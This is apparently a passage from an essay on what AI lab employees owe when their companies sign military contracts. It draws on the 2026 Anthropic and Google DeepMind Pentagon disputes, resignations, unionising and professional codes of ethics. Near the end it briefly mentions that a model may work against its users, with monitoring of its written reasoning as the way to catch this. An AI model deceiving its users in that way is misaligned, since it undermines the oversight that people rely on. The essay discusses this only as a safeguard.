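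Anthropic's refusal also did not keep Claude out of the war with Iran. Trump's order gave the Department of War six months to phase the model out. The bombing began the day after the order, and US commanders reportedly used Claude in the attacks, a kind of work Anthropic had not objected to.

The dispute may have improved OpenAI's terms. OpenAI added its clause on surveillance of Americans three days after signing, when it had an obvious reason to show that it was no less careful than Anthropic, the company it had just replaced. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. The clause is still more than the Pentagon had asked for, but nobody outside the negotiations can say how much of it OpenAI would have won without the dispute.

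### A campaign inside Google

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent the same months trying to stop Google from signing. He describes the effort in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, published in July. He avoids quoting private conversations, so readers have to take parts of his account on trust.

| Step | What Turner says | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Petition asking Jeff Dean to oppose a deal | About 250 colleagues signed within a day or two | The New York Times reported the petition |
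| Court brief supporting Anthropic | He recruited Dean and was responsible for 8 of the 18 DeepMind signatures | The brief is public, and Dean signed it; his recruiting rests on his word |
| Warnings to managers | Senior managers insisted that Google would not accept "all lawful use" terms | None |
| A 25-page proposal for contract limits | Hassabis asked him to have two senior policy staff assess it, and he never received a verdict | The text is public; its reception inside Google rests on his word |
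| Lunch with Dean on 17 March | Dean did not take up his idea of heading a review body | None |

Turner judged that Google would not care if a hundred research engineers resigned, but that ten people who were hard to replace might be enough, or even one. He also thought a large group would fall apart once the company offered a few members big bonuses to stay. He therefore hoped that Dean, who had signed the 2018 pledge, would tell Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he would leave if the company signed. Turner, who was in A's position, was applying the earlier comparison between A and the senior researcher.

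The proposal set two main limits on Google's AI. It would not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, and it would not turn bulk data into intelligence on people who were not already under investigation. Work on missile defence and logistics would still be allowed. A seven-person body chosen by the chief scientist would review defence contracts and report to staff once a year. Its advice would not be binding, but managers who overrode it would have to tell their AI employees. Turner says a leading expert on military law called the plan "actually pretty good".

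In February, Turner also sought help outside Google. He asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to speak up at a conference in Paris two days before Anthropic's deadline. On stage, Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" and said his association would probably poll its members about a statement. Turner says the association held no poll and published no statement, although it still had two months in which it could have influenced Google. This is only Turner's account, and an association that speaks for its members may reasonably move slowly.

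In April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to reject classified contracts, and Google then signed one. Under the contract, the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner points out that this wording does not bind the government. He infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because he thinks such a threat would have secured at least one binding limit. This is a guess, since Dean may have pushed hard and lost.

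Google defended the arrangement, saying that providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. Turner replies that Google probably cannot see any of the requests if the model runs on an isolated military network. When an interviewer asked Hassabis about DeepMind's old promise to stay out of military work, he said the world had become more dangerous and companies needed to work with governments. He also said the company's principles had not changed and had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

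That last claim is wrong about the text, because the 2018 principles named things Google would not do and the current ones do not. It is also difficult for a company to weigh benefits against harms when it does not know what its customer is doing. Hassabis's argument about a more dangerous world is stronger, and it could be a good reason to abandon a ban. People who change their minds for such a reason owe an open explanation to their colleagues and to anyone who relied on the pledge.

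### The people who left

Turner resigned after the deal, declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote his account. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security at Google, announced his resignation in June. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) takes its title from Mayrhofer's words and says he had come to see the decision as "unavoidable". In July, Turner knew of nobody else who had left over the contract.

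Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October. As Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. She began to doubt her employer when she learned of Project Nimbus, its cloud and AI contract with Israel. After the Pentagon deal, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working for a time. In a letter to colleagues, she wrote that she no longer believed the company's technology would benefit society on balance.

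Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* (2026) reported later that week that DeepMind staff had left over the contracts. Another DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, had criticised the company from inside in an essay titled "Trust is not Governance". Turner cites the essay to support his view that having people like Hassabis in the room had achieved too little.

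Liguori's case is the most useful for A. She had no military project to refuse, and her work on power grids was further from war than work on long documents. She objected to contributing to the company at all, which addresses the problem that researchers who decline military tasks can still make general improvements that the military uses. Google probably lost very little when one engineer left, though. There is no public sign that it changed the contract because of any of these departures, or that it struggled to fill the posts.

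In 2018 a petition and about a dozen resignations were enough to make Google end its work on Maven. By 2026 Google's rivals had already signed, and the government had just shown what it would do to a company that refused. Maven was also a single contract that Google could drop with little consequence, whereas the new deal affected its relations with the whole government. The same amount of protest will achieve less when the employer has more to fear from the government.

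### Delay, cost, precedent and reputation

None of these refusals demonstrably ended a military use. They had other effects, some of which are easy to miss.

The delays were short. Google signed two months after OpenAI, and staff protest may explain part of the delay. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the employees' court brief had added to their doubts. During the war with Iran, US forces hit about 340 targets a day, so even one day without a targeting tool could matter. But the Pentagon had OpenAI's model by then and was still using Claude.

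Refusal also raises the cost of the work. Trade associations told the court in California that the ban on Anthropic had frozen partnerships and forced contractors to rebuild products that used Claude. The government's retaliation caused much of this cost, since Anthropic had offered an orderly handover. An army that wants a tool badly enough will pay for the change, so cost is most likely to stop projects that officials already doubted.

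Past refusals can encourage later ones or discourage them. Eight years after the Maven protest, which drew a few thousand signatures, officials still remembered it and worried about it. Dean and other employees at Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic, a competitor, in court. But every AI company has also seen agencies cut off Anthropic within days, and 38 people who work in AI told the court that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's risks.

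The damage to Anthropic's reputation was smaller than the company had feared. The government's lawyers pointed out that its valuation had risen since the dispute began, although Lin noted that her injunction had held off the worst effects. Some agencies soon wanted its products again, and by April the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use Mythos, the company's new model. A lab with a model that others can't match can survive a refusal that might ruin a weaker lab, and an employee with rare skills has a similar advantage.

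Disputes also make information public. Before 2026 the public knew little about the limits in military AI contracts. The government's dispute with Anthropic put emails, contract terms and the government's reasons into court records, which employees at every lab can now read. These disclosures did not save anyone in Iran, but they make it harder for managers and staff to claim ignorance.

### Refusals that leave no record

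These cases are a poor sample, because refusals usually become famous when someone loses a public dispute. If a manager listens to an engineer's objection and quietly drops a bid, neither has much reason to tell a reporter.

In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after its entry had been selected to go forward. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records obtained by Bloomberg showed that the decision had followed an internal ethics review. Without the leak, outsiders would have taken it for an ordinary business decision. The contest presumably continued with other entrants, so the refusal changed what Google did without stopping the project.

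The public record could make objections look much less effective than they are. Suppose, hypothetically, that employees object to 100 military projects and stop 20 of them, and that 10% of the successes and half of the failures become public. Outsiders will then know of two successes and 40 failures, and will conclude that objections work about 5% of the time instead of 20%.

The error could be smaller, because many failed refusals also get no publicity. Rotblat concealed his reasons, and an engineer who leaves without a word and is replaced within a month makes no headlines. If only one failure in ten became public, outsiders would see two successes and eight failures, and their estimate would be right. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. Companies could help by publishing how many military projects their reviews have turned down, without naming the customers.

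## What lab staff may be obliged to do

Outsiders may seldom hear of the objections that succeed, but lab staff still have to decide what to do, and most of their options involve much less sacrifice than resigning. Anyone who thinks A must resign has to explain why smaller steps aren't enough. The view that A has no obligations also needs a defense, because it implies that A needn't even ask a manager what the army does with the model.

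### Asking and objecting

In its code of ethics, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), a professional body, calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, ACM says the system should be reassessed frequently while in use or not deployed. A lab may be unable to reassess a system on a classified network. Read strictly, the code would then rule out deployment unless the military reassesses the system itself.

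Staff can therefore ask their managers who does it, and what the lab has asked the Pentagon about particular strikes. The answers may be secret, but a manager can usually say whether the company has asked. Asking takes only an email, so everyone at a lab with "any lawful use" terms has good reason to do it. It can't prevent a strike, but it shows managers that their staff care about the answer, and it leaves the person who asked with fewer excuses.

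ACM also obliges computing professionals to report signs of risks that might lead to harm. This duty falls mainly on B, who sees the platform in use. Objections tend to achieve more when they come with a remedy. *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment*, from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, discusses an intern who had refused to design a wasteful irrigation system for a resort in a dry region. The board accepted his right to refuse but thought he could do more good by offering a design that used less water. B could likewise propose that the platform show the date of every record behind a recommendation, which might have made officers look again at the school in Minab.

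### Asking for limits in the contract

Alex Turner concludes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that society can't rely on well-meaning people to stand firm. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that managers cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. According to the Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off*, the public can't independently check whether the limits in OpenAI's contract work, because the deployment is classified. Staff should therefore ask what the limits are and how anyone would detect a breach.

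Only managers can negotiate the terms of a contract, and they have the most influence before they sign or renew it. Other staff have a duty to tell them what to ask for before then.

Critics reply that companies have no business setting such terms. Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces (reported in Wiblin 2026). He argues that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires somebody to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, so a company that enforces the ban gains a say in decisions that belong to the government.

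Scott Rutter, a retired US Army officer, makes a related criticism in *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He objects to "regulation by contract", under which a company founder's conscience becomes the rule for some of the most consequential uses of technology. He also finds Anthropic's position inconsistent, because its models were used to support the bombing of Iran while the company objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

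Anthropic's supporters often take this objection too lightly. If a chief executive decided that a small country's defence against invasion was unjust and forbade its army to use the model, many people who admired Anthropic's refusal would be appalled, and voters could not remove the executive.

Wiblin answers that Luckey's appeal to democracy conflates the claim that elected leaders should command the armed forces with the claim that private citizens must supply whatever those leaders ask for. A person can accept the first and reject the second. He also points out that Anthropic could not have cut off the military suddenly, and that the government accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI. A far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits that would bind a less scrupulous successor.

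He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. This is weaker evidence, because a poll doesn't settle which restrictions people want or who should interpret them.

The blogger Ben Thompson argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, no government will let a private company control it, so resisting was naive. Wiblin accepts that governments may behave this way but denies that this makes it acceptable. He adds that a government with this fear would regulate the whole industry, but this one punished a single company over contract terms.

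The ordinary rules of buying and selling answer much of Luckey's objection. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, argue that the Pentagon can reasonably insist on products that meet its needs, and companies can decide whether to supply them. A refusal doesn't leave the Pentagon without AI, because it already runs dozens of open-weight models. Sanders and Schneier object only to the government's threats. Democratic authority is thus a good reason for a lab not to demand a veto over operations once it has signed a contract, but it doesn't oblige the lab to sign, or to hide its conditions from a customer who is free to go elsewhere.

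Sanders and Schneier think that neither the buyer nor the seller acts for the public, and that people who find mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable should get laws passed against them. Rutter wants a standing panel of technologists, commanders, lawyers and civil-liberties advocates to set binding standards, including the minimum human control over lethal force. A former secretary of the Air Force has recommended legislating acceptable uses, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, but proposals in Congress have made little progress.

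Employees who want contract limits should therefore support the same limits in law, which would bind rival labs and outlast a change of management. This also addresses Luckey's complaint, since elected representatives would then set the rules.

### Declining a task

The ACM holds that a professional's own ethical judgement should be the "final guide" in deciding whether to work on an assignment. When a system causes harm by design, the people responsible must also ensure that the harm is justified. B's platform helps officers kill people, so B needs a positive reason to think the killing is justified, and being unsure is a reason to stop. A's work on long documents causes no harm by design, so A doesn't have the same obligation.

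The engineers' board is more permissive. In its hypothetical case, Engineer Z works on equipment that makes munitions safer for soldiers to handle and faster to load in combat. Z emails the firm's leaders, saying he or she will finish the project but wants to join a team that does no munitions work. The board considers the request ethical and calls the right to follow one's conscience a fundamental human right. It also suggests that staying on such a project may be the best way to save lives, and declines to judge the ethics of war. If the firm can't accommodate Z, the board expects Z will have to resign.

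Employees who refuse military work have little legal protection. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in an Indiana foundry until his employer moved him to a department that built tank turrets. He quit, and the state refused him unemployment benefits. He said his beliefs forbade him to help make armaments, according to the US Supreme Court's 1981 judgment. The court ruled that the state had to treat a religiously motivated resignation as "good cause", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Thomas v. Review Board of Indiana Employment Security Division*. Thomas won benefits but did not get his job back, and because the ruling rests on religious freedom, it offers little to a researcher whose objection is political.

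German employees are in a somewhat better position. A court considered whether an employer could make someone drive a "Bundeswehrtram", a tram named after the German armed forces. According to the summary published in Gesetze Bayern's *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026), employers must take account of a serious conflict of conscience when they give instructions, if the employee has disclosed it. They can still overrule the objection after considering it. Because the protection depends on disclosure, it makes sense for employees to tell a manager early and in writing.

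An engineer who declines a task avoids doing something they think wrong, but the work may still get done. Engineers have a duty to decline when the task itself is wrong, for instance if officers asked B to hide estimates of civilian harm because the estimates slowed down approvals. B could not excuse complying by saying that another engineer would have agreed.

### Whether refusing can be wrong

Some defenders of military work think that capable engineers have a duty to take part. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), Jai Galliott, who has worked for armed forces, argues against Forge that people with more power and skill must do more when problems arise. Because states settle many of their gravest disputes by force, he thinks it unreasonable for the people best able to make weapons safer to leave the work to a less reputable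 manufacturer. Safer weapons could, for example, abort a strike on recognising a Red Cross symbol or carry a list of schools and hospitals that they must not attack.

Galliott suggests that it can be wrong for a designer to refuse something that everyone else has approved and requires. If the public doesn't endorse a war, he holds the politicians responsible for it, not the designer.

John Forge, who opposes weapons research (see the section on foreseeability), replies that causing harm is wrong unless it prevents at least as much harm, but failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy. On his view, nobody is ever obliged to do weapons work. This is hard to accept, because most of us would blame an engineer who could easily repair the only system protecting a city from missiles but refused because the work was dull.

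Researchers can therefore have a duty to support just defence, depending on the cause, the customer's conduct and how much their help matters. They can also meet it selectively, by working on missile defence and refusing to work on target lists. Galliott allows for this, since he wants manufacturers to let designers refuse certain projects without fear of reprimand. His appeal to what everyone else has sanctioned is less helpful in practice, because the public seldom agrees about a war. A list of protected schools would have failed in Minab if it had relied on the military's own records.

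Forge condemns designing weapons, but he thinks the Soviet factories that built tanks to fight the Germans were justified. Hosting a model for one customer is closer to supplying tanks than to publishing a design. This suggests that a lab could help a country under attack through a hosted service and still refuse to publish the weights, though Forge doesn't draw this conclusion.

Galliott objects that Forge's reasoning would also condemn car designers. Forge answers that designers are always responsible for the primary purpose of what they design, and that only weapons have killing as their primary purpose. An engineer who rejects Forge's ban and accepts some defence work needs a way to decide which projects to take. Fichtelberg (2006), in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers*, draws on the just war tradition, in which wars are judged by whether they have a just cause and whether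 those fighting them spare civilians.

### Keeping a pledge or withdrawing it

ACM members undertake to honour their commitments. That covers the people at Google who signed the 2018 pledge against supporting lethal autonomous weapons. Turner sees three honest options for signatories whose company has signed an unrestricted deal. They can explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold to it and why, or quit. He also says that a pledge is supposed to bind even when keeping it requires sacrifice. When signatories stay and keep quiet, everyone who negotiates with them learns to trust their next promise less.

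A signatory might reply that a contract can fail to prohibit autonomous weapons without supporting them. Turner answers in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He dismisses the reply too quickly. Supplying a general model that an army might build into a weapon is less direct than working on the weapon, and a reasonable person could have signed the pledge thinking only of direct work. But this explanation falls under the first of Turner's options, and signatories who believe it can publish it in a paragraph.

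The duty to explain is strongest for well-known signatories, because other people joined or trusted the company partly on their word. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist whom Turner had lobbied, left Google in the summer of 2026. Turner credits him with honouring the pledge, but notes that nothing public connects his departure with the Pentagon deal. If Dean did leave because of the deal, saying so would have strengthened the norm more than leaving without giving a reason.

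### Organising with colleagues

Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist military pressure for looser limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Signing such a letter takes little time, and managers can easily ignore it.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind employees in Britain who belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted by 98% to seek union recognition, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). They asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds (Fortune, 2026). The campaign also included "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini. Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* lists broader demands,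 including an end to use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military.

After the talks failed, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, on 12 November to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The company would have to respect the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED. A union officer said management had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google DeepMind said it had listened to both supporters and opponents and acted in good faith.

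On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that a vote was coming soon and that the union would negotiate for about 1,200 people if more of them voted yes than no. If just over half took part, a little more than 300 yes votes would be enough.

A union can make the binding agreement that the students in the mouse experiment lacked. An engineer who refuses military work alone risks their career and may change nothing, but a negotiated right to refuse protects everyone who uses it. Colleagues who support military work can fairly object to a union speaking for them on foreign policy. That objection applies to the demand to end all US military use, but hardly to an individual right to refuse, which leaves those colleagues free to do the work.

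Lab staff are not obliged to join a union, but those who have watched managers ignore repeated objections and still want limits on military use have a good reason to join and share the risk their more active colleagues are taking.

### Disclosing wrongdoing

The ACM accepts that employees may have to "blow the whistle" when leaders fail to act on a serious risk, but warns that careless reports can also do harm. Its members may break confidentiality to report evidence that someone has broken the law or the ACM's code, but should normally disclose that evidence only to the appropriate authorities.

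ACM's *Automated Active Response Weaponry* is an invented case about a defence contractor, Q Industries, whose robots first use tear gas and later, at the request of several governments, lethal force. Some engineers resign and plan to speak publicly, and the company sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements. ACM judges that the engineers would be right to speak, but also that the lawsuit is justified and that they must accept the consequences.

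Engineers who disclose confidential information have their profession's approval but still face legal bills. If the information is classified, they may also be prosecuted. This legal risk makes sense if confidentiality agreements are to mean anything, but it is also why few people will disclose anything until the law protects them.

Disclosure can achieve what no internal review can, as the Guardian's sources showed in Microsoft's case. Staff have a duty to disclose when the wrong is grave, the evidence is good, managers have had a chance to act, and disclosure could still prevent harm. If B reported that the unit kept accepting excessive civilian deaths and the managers did nothing, B should go to military investigators or legislators with the authority to hear the disclosure. A disagreement about whether the army should use AI at all doesn't meet these conditions.

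### Staying or leaving

The usual argument against resigning is that less careful people will take over. Rutter warns that work American companies refuse will go to competitors with weaker commitments. This argument is stronger for some employees than for others. A careful engineer in B's post may build in warnings that a careless one would leave out. But A's improvement to long-document work would be much the same whether or not the person making it had scruples, so A's scruples make a difference only if A voices them.

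People also stay because they hope to influence the company. Demis Hassabis has told his biographer that he once wanted guarantees that didn't depend on trust, but came to prefer real trust and a seat "at the table" when safety questions arose. He doubted that a governance board would do the right thing under pressure. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure, and also has shares in the company, friendships with colleagues, and a self-image tied to the firm. In his view, the Pentagon contract was the clearest test that Google's AI project may ever face, and nobody at the table won a binding limit. He therefore questions whether they steered the company at all.

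One contract is weak evidence for judging a whole career, and Turner admits that Hassabis may have averted something worse. Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review suggests that influence inside the company sometimes works. Some results may also be secret, so outsiders can't always tell whether staying has made a difference.

People who stay at a lab in the hope of influencing it can usually tell whether they are succeeding. They can write down what they expect to change before the next contract renewal and check the list then. If nothing on it has happened, hope of influence is no longer a good reason to stay. People who say they are saving their influence for a bigger fight should also help in ways that don't use up that influence, such as introducing a worried colleague to someone who can help. Turner accepts caution as an explanation for avoiding a public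 statement, but not for refusing private help.

Staff have a duty to resign if the lab itself has acted wrongly, for example by renewing a contract after credible reports of unlawful strikes, and internal protest has failed. The duty is weaker for someone who would lose a visa or be unable to support a family. An employee who resigns achieves more by giving a reason that others can check.

### Repairing harm

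The ACM code of ethics requires people responsible for unintended harm to undo or mitigate it as far as they can. Staff can press the lab to preserve records, help investigators, correct the fault and, if its sale was reckless, contribute to compensation. Engineers can do some of this without accepting blame. An engineer who finds out why the platform made the strike easier to approve can't undo the forty deaths in the building, but may prevent others.

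### What each of the four owes

ACM places greater responsibility on leaders, including those with informal influence. Galliott thinks that duties grow with power, and Turner asked the most of the people at Google who had the most power. They disagree about almost everything else, so their agreement here is a good guide. Duties also depend on knowledge, because people can't report a danger they have no way to see.

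D owes the least. D could answer questions about the method honestly, support legislation, and think about likely users before choosing the next topic. If a defence agency offers D a grant to run models on military vehicles, D faces the same questions as B.

A should ask how the army uses the model, object in writing to terms that set no real limits, and support colleagues who take greater risks. A needn't resign just because the lab sells to an army, but should prepare to leave if credible reports of unlawful strikes bring no response. The senior researcher with A's views has greater obligations, because managers know that person would be hard to replace, and should tell them before the contract is final which terms would make staying impossible.

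B has the heaviest duties of the four. B should build safeguards into the platform, report officers who accept excessive civilian deaths, and stop working for a unit that continues anyway. B should take these steps sooner than A because B is the first at the company to learn of a pattern.

C took the job to prevent harm, so C has to check whether the work is preventing it. C can also ask for things few others would think of. Turner warns that a classified data centre won't by default have people trained to read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Reading that reasoning is one of the main ways to catch a model working against its users. C could propose that the lab train military engineers to do this, and could test the model on realistic targeting tasks before the next renewal. If managers keep refusing such requests while using C's safety work to sell the model, C has a stronger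 reason to leave than A does.
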